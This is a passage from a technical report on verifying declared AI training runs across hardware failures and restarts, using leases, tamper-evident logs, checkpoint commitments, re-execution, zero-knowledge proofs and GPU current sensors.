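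Puzzles could replace plain heartbeats during a restart, but a prover could pause the undeclared job to solve each one. A one-second puzzle every 30 seconds would take only about 3% of the GPU's time. A puzzle that filled the GPU's memory would delay that job more, because the prover would have to move the undeclared model out and back. At the earlier estimate of five seconds to fill an H100's memory, the two moves would take a third of each 30-second period. However, the puzzle would also displace the training state that healthy GPUs may hold while they wait.

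The prover might also send the puzzle to an identical GPU nearby. Monfared and colleagues argue that slower processors and remote clouds would struggle to answer in time, but a spare H100 in the same building is harder to rule out. The verifier could reduce this risk by testing all the GPUs at once, including the spares. An external current sensor like the one tested in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* would avoid interrupting the GPUs.

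### Logs for the time when nobody is listening

Heartbeats depend on the network as well as the device. If a cable fails, the verifier receives nothing, even though the server may still be able to record everything it does. *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) separates taking a measurement from delivering it. The device measures itself on a schedule and stores the results, and the verifier collects them later.

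Each entry contains the time t, a hash of the device's memory and an authentication code:

M_t = (t, H(memory), MAC_K(t, H(memory)))

H is the hash function, and MAC_K is a code that only someone with the secret key K can calculate. The device keeps K and the measuring program in protected hardware but can store the log in ordinary memory. Malware could delete or alter log entries but couldn't forge new ones, and the verifier would treat missing or altered entries as evidence of tampering. As in DARPA, software must not be able to change the clock. Otherwise, malware could delete an incriminating entry, set the clock back and let the device record a clean measurement for the same time.

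The log has a fixed number of slots, and new entries eventually overwrite the oldest, so the verifier has to collect entries before that happens. At one measurement a minute, a log would need 3,180 slots to cover the longest interruption on Lablup's cluster, which lasted 53 hours. With 32-byte hashes and codes, the log would take up less than 250 kB.

Choosing what to measure is harder on a GPU. On a small 1 GHz test board, Carpent and colleagues needed 286 milliseconds to measure 10 MB, and the time grew in proportion to memory size. At that rate, measuring 80 GB would take 38 minutes. A modern GPU server would be much faster, but GPU memory changes at every training step, so the verifier would have no fixed value to compare with the hash. A log of program hashes and signed activity counters would be more useful.

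Without a running counter, the log also misses anything that begins and ends between two measurements. A prover who knows that the device measures itself once a minute can run undeclared work for 50 seconds and remove it before the next measurement. Carpent and colleagues suggest irregular intervals, chosen by a random number generator that uses the secret key. In their example, each interval has a minimum length, so a prover who can see a new entry appear in the log would know that the device won't measure itself again for at least that long.

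A better schedule would make the next measurement equally likely at every moment. If measurements came once a minute on average, a 40-second burst of undeclared work would have a 51% chance, or e^(−40/60), of falling between measurements. The chance that ten such bursts would all go unmeasured is about 0.1%. These figures assume that a measurement taken during a burst would reveal it, but a hash of an approved training program would not.

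Carpent and colleagues also consider devices that cannot always stop for a measurement. Such a device could abort a measurement and try again later, but malware could do the same and claim the device was busy. The verifier would need outside information to judge each excuse. The same problem arises when an operator says that diagnostics or a repair prevented a measurement.

ERASMUS was designed to detect malware, so applying it to power failures is again an inference. A server that loses its network connection can keep measuring itself and deliver a complete log when the connection returns, but a server that loses power takes no measurements. If the log was in working memory, the server also loses any earlier entries that the verifier had not yet collected. Permanent storage would preserve those entries, and a boot counter could confirm that the server had restarted. But the log would still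 have no entries for the time without power, and a prover could create the same gap by switching off the component that keeps the log while the GPUs ran on another host.

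## Leases: permissions that expire unless renewed

The verifier can tell from a missing heartbeat that a server has stopped reporting, but the server's GPUs can keep computing. A lease would stop them, because the hardware shuts itself off if its permission isn't renewed in time. The verifier doesn't have to reach the server or find out why it stopped reporting.

### How an expiry date deals with silence

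Leases come from research on file servers. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) define a lease as a contract that gives its holder certain rights over property for a limited time. In their system, workstations keep local copies of files from a central server. While a workstation holds a lease on a file, the server won't let anyone change that file without the workstation's approval. The workstation can therefore use its copy without checking whether it is still current.

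Sometimes somebody wants to change the file and one of the workstations doesn't answer, perhaps because it has crashed or a cable has failed. If the server's guarantee never expired, the server would have to wait indefinitely or break the guarantee by making the change anyway. The Andrew file system, an earlier design, made the change, and a workstation that had lost contact could keep using the old version until its next check, up to ten minutes later. With a ten-second lease, the server waits at most ten seconds before making the change. By then the lease has also expired on the workstation's own clock, without any message from the server, so the workstation has to contact the server before using the file again.

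Expiry also helps when the server crashes. If the server has lost its list of leases but still has a record of the longest term it granted, it can wait that long and then treat all the old leases as expired. A verifier that lost its records could do the same.

Gray and Cheriton assume that the workstations follow the rules. A prover with an undeclared workload would rather ignore the expiry, so the hardware has to enforce it. The hardware must therefore measure the lease's term in a way the prover can't change.

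### Keeping time on the prover's machine

A lease is unsafe if the holder's clock runs slow, because the holder may continue after the lease has expired on the granter's clock. A fast clock at the granter has the same effect, as Gray and Cheriton point out, while a fast clock at the holder or a slow one at the granter only causes extra renewals. If a chip timed its lease with a clock as slow as the TPM specification allows, a ten-minute lease could last almost 15 minutes.

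A prover could also slow the clock on purpose. *T-LEASE* (Trach, Faqeh and colleagues, 2021) tries to prevent this on Intel processors with SGX, a feature that runs a program in a protected area of memory called an enclave. The operating system can't read or change the enclave's memory, but it controls most of the clocks the enclave could use. It can set the processor's time counter back, or slow it down by running the enclave in a virtual machine. The TPM's clock is harder to change, but requests to it pass through the operating system, which can delay the reply until the lease has expired.

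T-Lease watches for interrupts because the operating system has to interrupt the enclave before it can tamper with the time counter. The enclave writes a zero to a memory field that the processor overwrites at every interrupt. If the zero is still there at the next check, there has been no interrupt and the measured time is reliable. If the zero is gone, the enclave may have been stopped for any length of time, so it must renew its lease before continuing. The enclave also checks the counter's speed against the processor's random number generator, which has its own clock.

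The speed check is rough, because the generator's response time varies between 7,000 and 10,500 cycles. Trach and colleagues also used a model checker, a program that searches every possible state of a small version of the system. They found that the leases stay safe against an attacker who changes clock speeds by up to 50%, as long as the granter counts a term three times as long as the holder's. Three times is enough because a holder's clock at half speed takes 20 minutes to count ten, and a granter's clock running 50% fast counts 30 in the same time. A verifier with an accurate clock would only need to allow for the holder's slow clock, and should assume that a ten-minute lease may last 20 minutes.

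Reading the time this way takes about 30 nanoseconds when there are no interrupts. But every interrupt forces a renewal, and Trach and colleagues reconfigured their test machines to have fewer interrupts. T-Lease runs on a server's main processor, and nobody seems to have built an equivalent inside a GPU.

### Expiring licences for AI chips

Two American think tanks, CNAS and RAND, described leases for AI chips in 2024. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* proposes an operating licence, a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. A security module on the chip checks the key and blocks the chip if the key has expired. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. RAND's version is called offline licensing. According to Ansari, an expired licence would cut the GPU to 1% of its performance, so 16,384 GPUs could do only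 as much work as about 160 unrestricted ones. RAND compared the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that locks and unlocks processor features.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a firmware version. The regulator signs each licence, which names one chip, has a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles. The chip checks the signature, records the serial number so the licence cannot be reused, and counts down the cycles, stopping when they run out. The example licence allows 10^15 cycles, or about six days at 2 GHz.

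These terms would be hard to shorten. The safest place to record used licences is in fuses that the chip can blow but not restore, and Petrie guesses that a chip has only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence uses one fuse, 200 fuses would last more than three years with six-day licences, but only 33 hours with ten-minute ones. Alternatively, the chip could request a new permission with a fresh random number every time it starts.

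In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) describes a more secure design with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block controls some essential function, such as addition or the routing of data. It has an allowance of operations that is zero when the chip powers on, rises with each valid licence and falls by one with each operation. When the allowance is zero, the block stops its part of the chip. Anyone who wanted to use the chip without permission would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Even 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

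Counting cycles or operations avoids much of the clock problem, because slowing the chip down makes the licence last longer but gives the prover no more computation. But an allowance of operations doesn't run down while the chip is idle. If a job fails when its GPUs have three hours' worth of operations left, the operator can use some of them for undeclared work during the repair. The verifier might notice later that the run needed more licences than its declared computation should require, but would have to allow for repeated training steps and diagnostics.

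These chip licences are all still proposals. In April 2026, Ansari classed hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests that chips without a permanent connection could check licences offline and renew them when a connection or a physical delivery is available. It also warns that chips without these mechanisms will remain in use long after new chips have them.

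The working examples, such as T-Lease, are software for ordinary processors. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (Fernandez, Brito and colleagues, 2023) describes another, which uses leases backed by trusted hardware to control which instances of an application may run. CNAS (2024) also mentions a demonstration by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and the start-up Mithril Security, in which the security module of an Intel processor restricted unauthorized use of an AI model.

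Most of the chip proposals addressed export controls, where the typical offender is a smuggler. A smuggled chip should never receive a renewal, so it makes little difference whether its last licence runs for a day or a week. But a prover under a treaty has valid licences and may want to misuse them for a few minutes at a time.

### A lease on the chip or on the workload

What the lease permits matters most in a restart. A chip lease allows a chip to run any program, while a workload lease allows only a program whose measured hash the verifier has approved.

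A chip lease hardly interferes with restarts. If the training program crashes, the lease is still valid, so the operator can run diagnostics, load a checkpoint and resume training without asking anybody. The operator can also run anything else in the meantime. The lease has an effect only if it expires during the restart or the chip loses power. In both of Petrie's designs, a chip that powers off loses the rest of its allowance. The firmware version can store spare licences and start again with one of those. In the 2025 design, the chip has to request a new licence each time it powers on, so the verifier would at least learn that it had powered on.

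A strict workload lease ends when the program does, and the chip then won't compute until it receives a new one. This prevents operators from running undeclared work during the gap, but it also means they need more leases to make honest repairs. Suppose a job fails at 14:00. At 14:02 the operator requests a lease for the diagnostic program and runs tests until 14:07. At 14:08, with a spare server in place, the operator requests leases for the training program on every GPU in the job, even the healthy ones. If the program crashes again while loading, every GPU needs another lease. The job on Lablup's cluster that failed 30 times in a row would have needed 30 sets of leases.

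The verifier could grant these requests automatically if it already knew the program. A hot update to the code takes only about a minute, but unless the verifier has approved the new code in advance, the run has to wait for a review that could take far longer.

Diagnostics need their own leases, and some diagnostics are small training runs. A verifier could limit the lease for ByteRobust's one-step training test to about a minute and to fixed weights and inputs, and could also check the output. The replay test is harder to limit because it runs a cut-down version of the real job, which may look much like an undeclared job.

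Workload leases are also further from being built than chip leases. Petrie mentions licences for particular weights or approved workloads only as future work. The chip would need to reliably identify what it is running, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem, especially when the prover tries to disguise the code. Because weights change at every step of training, a training lease would have to name the program and the checkpoint it starts from, rather than particular weights.

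### How much time an unexpired lease leaves

A weaker workload lease would be easier to build. The chip would check the program only when it receives the lease, and the lease would stay valid until it expires, even if that program has crashed and another has taken its place. The new program could use the remaining time for undeclared work.

Suppose that the term is ten minutes and that each chip renews its lease only when the old one expires. A failure at a random moment then leaves five minutes on average. For the 419 unexpected interruptions of the Llama 3 run, the total is

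419 × 5 minutes ≈ 35 hours, or 2.7% of 54 days

At 4×10^14 FLOP per second on each of 16,384 GPUs, that is enough for about 8×10^23 FLOP. The upper bound without a lease was 130 hours, so a ten-minute term removes almost three-quarters of it. A one-minute term leaves 3.5 hours, or 0.27% of the run, which is enough for about 8×10^22 FLOP. This is a little below the European Commission's threshold of 10^23 for general-purpose models.

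Setup time reduces these figures further. If undeclared work takes a time s to set up, and the term T is longer than that, the average usable time after a failure is

(T − s)² / 2T

With a setup time of one minute, a ten-minute term leaves about four usable minutes instead of five. A one-minute term leaves none.

These averages apply only to real failures. An operator can deliberately stop the job just after a renewal and keep almost the whole term. With ten-minute leases, 419 stops timed this way would leave a total of about 70 hours of unexpired lease time. The verifier could require the operator to give up the leases before any planned stop, but an operator who wanted the extra time would describe the stop as a failure.

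A shorter term means more renewals. With a one-minute term, 16,384 chips need about 273 renewals a second, compared with 27 for a ten-minute term. That should be manageable, and using one lease for all eight GPUs in a server would reduce the one-minute rate to 34 a second. Gray and Cheriton, writing about file servers, also recommend renewing many leases in a single request. In *Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems*, Yin, Alvisi and colleagues found that grouping leases could cut server messages by 40% in a simulation based on web traffic.

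Petrie's security blocks would need far more renewals because each block has its own licence. One of his calculations assumes 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences a day for each block. On 16,384 chips that is about 380 licences a second, and a one-minute term would raise it to 273,000. The requests also send data out of the building, which Petrie estimates at about 10 kB, apparently per chip. He notes that this may raise fears of leaks, especially at data centres with no outside connection. With a request every minute, each chip would send 14 MB a day.

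### When the verifier can't be reached

If renewals stop because the network or the verifier's servers have failed, compliant chips stop too. In a synchronous job, one expired lease halts the whole run. If 16,384 chips renewed their leases only at expiry, and at different times, the first lease would expire a fraction of a second after the outage began.

Chips therefore have to renew early. In one of their case studies, Trach and colleagues set the renewal interval to a fifth of the term. With a ten-minute term, chips renew every two minutes, and the run can survive an eight-minute outage. But whenever a failure occurs, the chips have between eight and ten minutes left on their leases, or nine on average instead of five.

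The table applies this to the Llama 3 run. The totals assume that every restart lasts at least as long as the time left on the lease.

| Term | Renewal | Outage the run can survive | Average time left after a failure | Total for 419 failures | Undeclared FLOP, at most | Renewals per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | at expiry | none | 5 minutes | 35 hours (2.7%) | 8×10^23 | 27 |
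| 10 minutes | every 2 minutes | 8 minutes | 9 minutes | 63 hours (4.9%) | 1.5×10^24 | 137 |
| 1 minute | at expiry | none | 30 seconds | 3.5 hours (0.27%) | 8×10^22 | 273 |
| 1 minute | every 12 seconds | 48 seconds | 54 seconds | 6.3 hours (0.49%) | 1.5×10^23 | 1,365 |

A lease that lets an honest run survive eight minutes without contact also leaves at least eight minutes for undeclared work after a crash. No choice of term or renewal rate avoids this trade-off. The verifier cannot rely on cancelling the lease when it notices the crash, because the prover controls the network and could block the message.

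A strict workload lease avoids the trade-off because it ends when the program does, however much time is left. It could last for hours, so the job could keep running through a long verifier outage. The operator would need to reach the verifier only when the job restarted or needed diagnostics. If the verifier were unavailable at random 0.1% of the time, probably none of the 419 restarts would begin during an outage.

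With the weaker lease, the time lost to a short term depends on how reliable the verifier is. Suppose its service is down for 0.1% of the 54 days, in about 16 outages of five minutes each. A run with ten-minute leases, renewed every two minutes, would continue through all of them. With one-minute leases, each outage would stop the run for about four minutes, and the restart would take perhaps another ten. The total loss would be 3.7 hours, or 0.3% of the run, though the chips could do no undeclared work while they had no valid lease.

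To cope with network failures, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery as a backup. Licences that long are sensible for catching smugglers, but for restarts they would be almost the same as having no lease, since few interruptions last for days.

States may worry more about who controls the renewals than about lost hours. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disabling political, because many states would not accept another party's power to switch off their chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. With a lease, however, a party can stop the chips by doing nothing. If every party had to sign each renewal, one refusal or broken server could halt the run. If one signature were enough, an ally of the prover could keep the chips running indefinitely. Requiring a majority would be a compromise,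 but Ansari notes that nobody has settled what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond.

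## Linking the checkpoint before a failure to the run after it

An operator with attested machines and a valid lease can still resume training from the wrong checkpoint, so the verifier needs separate evidence that the run after a restart follows from the run before it. The prover can supply part of this evidence by committing to each checkpoint before anything fails. The verifier can then re-run a few steps to test whether they produce the result the prover claims.

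### Committing to a checkpoint in advance

To commit to a checkpoint, the prover sends the verifier a hash of it and keeps the checkpoint itself. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, and the prover can't later produce a different checkpoint with the same hash. For large files, the usual method is a Merkle tree. The prover splits the checkpoint into pieces, hashes each piece, and then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. To prove that a piece belongs to the checkpoint, the prover shows the piece and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. With a million pieces, the proof includes about 20 of these hashes.

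*OVIG* (2026) describes such commitments for a model owner who has another party do the training. The protocol puts the data in a fixed order before hashing it, so the root should stay the same if the operator spreads the model over different machines after a restart. The owner also fixes the random seeds, data order, learning-rate schedule and numerical precision before training starts, so anyone checking the run can work out which batch belongs to which step.

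Frontier runs are less predictable because engineers often restart them to change code or data. Each change would need a new commitment before the job resumed. With Meta's replica system, the record would also have to list the replicas that contributed to each step, because a missing replica changes the update.

Commitments alone don't show that training took place. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a ledger with an entry for each step or checkpoint, containing the step number, the documents in the batch, test results and a commitment to the weights. According to the paper, this makes later changes to the record detectable but doesn't verify the computation. A prover could commit to invented weights, and someone would have to repeat part of the computation to catch that.

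### Re-running a random segment

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested a way to do this for scientists who check each other's models. The procedure has five steps:

1. The prover divides the run into segments of, say, 50 training steps. For each segment, it saves the starting checkpoint, the list of batches and the final weights.
2. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), the prover hashes these records into a Merkle tree and publishes the root.
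3. The verifier picks segments at random, using a number that did not exist when the prover published the root, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain.
4. The prover hands over the chosen segments. The verifier checks them against the root, loads each starting checkpoint and repeats the steps on the same batches.
5. The verifier compares its own final weights with the prover's.

The prover must commit before learning which segments will be checked, because otherwise it could do those segments honestly and invent the rest. A language model may see most of its data only once, so a verifier of large runs would want a root for every checkpoint instead of every epoch. With only one root per epoch, a failure could come before the prover had committed to anything.

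The comparison uses a relative error:

error = distance between the two final results / distance the weights moved in the verifier's re-run

If the prover skipped a segment and committed the same weights as its start and end, the error is 1. An honest prover can also get an error slightly above zero, because GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order and round the sums differently. The verifier therefore repeats some segments of its own training and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error it finds, or at a small fixed minimum if that is higher.

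Nguyen and colleagues tested this on three kinds of neural network with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion, about 800,000 times as many as the largest of these. The researchers combined the re-runs with a statistical test of the training record and reached F1 scores of 0.966, 0.906 and 0.976. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the system misses cheats or rejects honest runs. The system rejected no honest runs for two of the networks and 4.4% for the third.

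The re-runs accounted for nearly all of the detection. The statistical tests could hardly distinguish a partly invented run from an honest one, because the cheat had copied genuine statistics. If a share *s* of the segments is invented, the chance that *k* random checks all miss them is at most (1 − *s*)^*k*. With ten checks and 10% invented, this limit is 35%, and the measured miss rate was 31% to 49%, depending on the network. With half the run invented, every cheat was caught. A 95% chance of detection when 10% is invented would take 29 checks.

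In these tests, rounding differences on the image-recognition network pushed the tolerance as high as 0.84. One cheat passed because the verifier had drawn the segment in which training stopped. The first 35 of its 50 steps were genuine, so the error was only 0.58, below that verifier's tolerance of 0.65. A hardware failure can also cut a segment short, so the prover should close the segment there and start a new one when the job resumes.

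The full procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the model again, which would be infeasible for a frontier model. But most of that compute went to a complete reference run for the statistical test. Re-running ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds.

### From Proof-of-Learning to weight snapshots

Re-execution goes back to Proof-of-Learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a way to prove ownership of a model. The trainer keeps checkpoints and the data used between them, and a verifier reruns the training between some of the checkpoints. Later researchers found ways to forge records that passed the check with less computation than honest training.

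Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) adapted the idea to treaties. In his design, firmware on each chip interrupts the work at random moments, copies the part of the model in memory and records a hash of it. The moments have to be random, or the prover could swap in other weights just before each snapshot. The prover also keeps a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and checkpoints. When an inspector finds a snapshot on a chip, the prover must produce a transcript that leads to it, and the two sides re-run parts of that transcript on a cluster they both trust.

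The prover Shavit considers is harder to catch than the one in Proof-of-Learning, because it knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the training originally cost. Shavit left a provably secure method as an open problem, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test forgeries designed to survive re-execution.

### Joining two different runs

Nguyen and colleagues point out that their procedure doesn't require the segments to form one continuous run, so a prover could commit to segments from one run and submit the final model of another. Every segment could still pass its re-run. The fix is to check that each segment ends with the weights the next one starts from, and that the last segment ends with the submitted model. This only requires comparing hashes, but they have not implemented it.

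A restart gives the prover an opportunity to substitute different weights. During normal training, the state passes from one step to the next in the GPUs' memory. At a restart, a new program loads the state from a file, which the prover could replace. Suppose the declared run fails at step 10,000. During the repair, the prover trains the model further on undeclared data, then resumes from the altered weights, labelled "step 10,000". The segments before and after the failure would each reproduce perfectly, so only comparing the state before the failure with the state loaded at the restart would expose the change.

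The comparison should cover more than the weights. SciCheck records only the weights at the end of a segment, but it also records the optimizer state at the start of the next. A prover could therefore alter the optimizer state between segments without changing any of the hashes being compared. For restarts, the prover should commit to the complete state, including the position in the data.

Shavit warns of the opposite trick, in which a prover reports one long run as several shorter ones, each "initialized" where the last one ended. Meta reports using about 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train its largest Llama 3 model. Split into four equal parts at restarts, that training would look like four runs of 9.5×10^24 FLOP, each just below the European threshold of 10^25. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from weights produced by a known random number generator and a short seed, which the verifier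 can check. But companies have good reasons to build on existing models, so an agreement would need an exception for runs that name a committed parent and add its computation to their own total.

A constraint in Baker and colleagues makes joins harder to disguise as ordinary training. The verifier can require the training code to have the form of gradient descent:

new weights = old weights + *u*(current and earlier gradients)

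The function *u* has to be simple, for example under 10,000 characters of Python, to stop a prover from hiding finished weights in the training data and having the program copy them in. This limit should also work against joins, because a normal update wouldn't jump from one run's weights to another's. The prover might still build the jump into the code that calculates the loss, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such malicious code and data as an open problem.

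Random checks would probably miss a single false join, since any particular segment had only a 1.5% to 12% chance of being drawn in the SciCheck experiments. A verifier should instead re-run the first few steps after each restart. Five steps would be enough, because the weights move so little in that time that even ten minutes of undeclared training would produce a large error. If a step takes 20 seconds, as on Meta's largest cluster, re-running five steps after each of the 419 unexpected Llama 3 interruptions would take 11.6 hours on a cluster of the same size, or 0.9% of the 54 days. Checking a random tenth of the restarts would take a little over an hour, and a prover who made 22 false joins would still have only a 10% chance of escaping detection.

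### Work that a failure erases

A chain of matching checkpoints covers only the steps that led to the final model, so it leaves out rolled-back steps. On Lablup's cluster, 23 abnormal stops erased 22.6 hours of work in 1,294 hours of training, or 1.7%. At the H100 rate used earlier, 480 GPUs could do about 1.6×10^22 FLOP in those 22.6 hours.

Rolled-back steps make it harder to account for how the chips were used. One method in Baker and colleagues estimates how many chip-hours the declared work should have needed and compares that with the hours the chips were active. Rolled-back steps add to the active hours but not to the estimate, so an honest operator appears to have done undeclared work unless the verifier allows for them.

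The size of a single loss tells the verifier little. When Lablup's operators stopped a job just after a save, they lost 3 to 6 minutes, while unexpected failures late in an interval cost 2 to 3 hours. To verify a claimed loss, the two sides have to keep records that operators might otherwise throw away:

| Record | Who keeps it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Root of each checkpoint and the time it arrived | verifier | fixes the state the job must return to |
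| Complete checkpoint | prover | starting point for a re-run |
| Hashes of later states, sent as training proceeds | verifier | show how far the run had got before it failed |
| Batch order, seeds, code version and numerical settings | prover, with a hash sent to the verifier | allow the re-run to reproduce the lost steps |

Suppose a run saves a checkpoint at step 1,000, sends a hash of its state every ten steps and fails just after step 1,090. The verifier then holds nine hashes for the steps lost since the checkpoint. If the prover had stopped at step 1,030 and used the remaining time for something else, it could not have sent the last six hashes on time without doing those steps elsewhere. After an honest restart on a system that reproduces results exactly, the repeated steps should give the same nine hashes, so the verifier wouldn't need to re-run anything.

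The prover could cheat this comparison by secretly saving the state at step 1,090, loading it straight after the failure and sending the old hashes again while the GPUs did undeclared work. Matching hashes show only that the prover did the steps once. The verifier could address this by supplying a new random seed at each restart, which changes the order of the batches, so the prover can't know the new states without computing them. But the repeated steps would then no longer match the lost ones, so the verifier would have to re-run a sample of the lost steps, and the operator would lose a useful way to check that a repair worked.

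More frequent checkpoints shorten the gap between the last checkpoint and a failure. A standard formula gives the best interval between checkpoints as √(2 × time to save × average time between failures). With saves of 18 seconds and a failure every 56.2 hours, Lablup calculates an interval of 45 minutes for the main phase of training. The operators were saving every 133.5 minutes, so the shorter interval would have reduced the expected loss per failure by about two-thirds.

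Saving a checkpoint after every step, as ByteRobust does, reduces lost work much further. With a checkpoint every 33 minutes, the 419 Llama 3 interruptions would have erased about 115 hours of work, or up to 2.7×10^24 FLOP. If each interruption erased at most one 20-second step, the total would be at most 2.3 hours, or 5.5×10^22 FLOP. The verifier could then refuse to credit any lost work, and an honest operator would lose very little credit.

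The hashes take up almost no space, but re-execution needs the checkpoints themselves, which are difficult to store. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, calculate that the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up 810 GB, so saving them at every step would take 81 TB for 100 steps and 81 PB for a 100,000-step run. They suggest keeping only the most recent steps in full. To check an older step, the prover would start from a permanent checkpoint and replay the run exactly, using saved records of the optimizer, data loader, random seeds and the order in which the GPUs added numbers.

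### Checking the link without seeing the model

Re-execution gives somebody access to the weights and data, so Shavit requires a cluster that both sides trust. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting the prover show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses such proofs for fine-tuning that changes a small set of added parameters. Each proof links the hash of the state before a step to the hash of the state after it, so a false join would break the chain. The prover then combines the proofs into one for the whole run.

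Full training is much harder to prove. Baker and colleagues report an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply its cost by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that they believe would add only 2% to 10% to the cost, because it proves only a sample of the calculations. During training, the GPUs would hash six sets of intermediate results per layer at every step, while devices on the network independently hashed the traffic between servers. An auditor could later challenge any step, and the prover would repeat that step and prove that randomly chosen values agree with the hashes. If 4,605 values are checked from one set of results, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of the set is about 10^−20.

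Most of the added cost comes from making the GPUs produce exactly the same bits each time. In tests, this slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. The other figures are estimates for a model of Llama 3's size with a training budget of $100 million. A mixed programme of challenges would cost about $326,000. Proving one complete step after each interruption would cost about $14,000 a time, or $5.9 million for all 419 interruptions. Proving only one layer's forward calculation would cost $60 a time, or about $25,000 in total, but would test much less.

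Nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass, which computes the gradients, for a complete language model in the number formats GPUs use. The design excludes mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several sites.

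To catch extra training, the auditor compares the number of steps visible on the network with the number the prover has declared. After a restart, an honest prover would fail this comparison unless it had also declared the rolled-back steps. Hardware errors also complicate the audit, because a single silent data corruption looks the same as deliberate tampering, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 of them in a run of this size. If an operator restarts because of corrupted numbers, the steps before the restart may fail to reproduce even though nobody tampered with them.

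### Time is missing from the chain

All these methods test whether one state follows from another, so a valid link proves that the declared run continued but doesn't rule out other computation during the interruption. If a job stops at step 1,000 and resumes from the same state, the hashes match whether the interruption lasted ten minutes or ten hours, regardless of what the GPUs did in that time. The verifier can put an upper bound on the interruption's length by recording when the last commitment before the failure and the first one after it arrived.

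Shavit's snapshots could provide some evidence about the interval between the checkpoint and the restart, because the firmware takes them whether or not the declared job is running. His example assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days. On 16,384 chips, about 21 snapshots would fall within an average Llama 3 interruption of 18.6 minutes, and the prover would have to explain the memory contents in each. Undeclared training on the whole cluster would very likely leave a trace. On a single server with eight GPUs, the chance of a snapshot in that time is about 1%. The inspector also has to obtain the records from the right chips. Shavit's firmware does not yet exist, so a verifier would need some other way to observe what the machines do while the job is down.

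## Monitoring the hardware from outside while the job is down

A verifier can observe a stopped machine with a sensor that doesn't depend on it. One example is a current probe, a coil that an inspector clamps around a GPU's power cable. It picks up the magnetic field of the current, so it needs no connection to the GPU's circuits. If the device that records the probe's readings has its own power supply, network link and signing key, it can keep working when the training program crashes, the host reboots or the operator replaces the server. A building-wide power cut would still stop it unless it has a battery, and somebody has to guard it against tampering.

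Such a sensor helps the verifier interpret missing heartbeats. Suppose a server sends none for ten minutes. If its GPUs drew no current, they were off and computed nothing. If they drew the low current of an idle chip, a network or software fault is a plausible explanation. If the current looked like that of a training run, the verifier has reason to investigate.

### Comparing the current with the declared work

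The closest test of this idea is *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, in which Tom Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one NVIDIA H200 GPU running a small language model (168 million parameters). The declared work was idling, reading prompts and generating text. Training was undeclared, and Kimpson disguised it in five ways.

His method, the signature check, has four steps:

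1. The verifier records the current while the GPU does only declared work, and cuts the recording into five-second windows.
2. A program calculates 25 features of each window, which describe the pattern of the fluctuations but not their size. From these it learns what declared work looks like.
3. The verifier makes a second recording of declared work and sets the alarm threshold so that 95% of its windows fall below it.
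4. During monitoring, an alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

The program never needs an example of hidden training, which is useful because a verifier can't anticipate every disguise.

The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows for every disguise. On a separate test day, Kimpson alternated text generation with training episodes that lasted from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor caught all 188 episodes he scored, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The GPU was idle for nearly all of that time, which resembles a restart. The test included only 28 minutes of text generation, so the false-alarm rate for text generation could be as high as six an hour.

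The results depend heavily on the two reference recordings. When both contained only text generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle, which a verifier would at least notice. When only the second recording included idling, the check failed without warning. The idle windows looked so abnormal that they raised the threshold, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

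An operator could cause the same failure by training secretly while the verifier makes the second recording. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 genuine ones, the monitor completely missed one of the disguised runs. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recordings and then test the monitor with known training. That training has to resemble the disguised work, because ordinary training still set off the alarm even with the 18 windows added.

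### Reference recordings for a restart

Kimpson didn't test restarts, so applying his method to them is inference. In a real training run, the reference has to include training because that is the declared work, and this weakens the check. When ordinary full training made up 7% of the first recording, the monitor no longer detected another run of the same kind. Undeclared training is easier to detect during a restart, because for a while the declared job shouldn't be training at all. The verifier could switch to a reference without training when the operator reports a stop, and switch back at the first training step.

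Each stage of the restart would need its own recording:

| Stage | What the GPUs do | What the test showed |
|---|---|---|
| Job hangs | run a small program that checks for data | not tested |
| Waiting | nothing | one false alarm in 8.35 hours |
| Loading | mostly wait, with bursts of copying | not tested |
| Diagnostics | anything from data exchange to a small training run | similar non-AI work, left out of the reference, kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time |
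| First step | compile code, then train slowly | not tested, but the only text-generation windows flagged were the first of each run |

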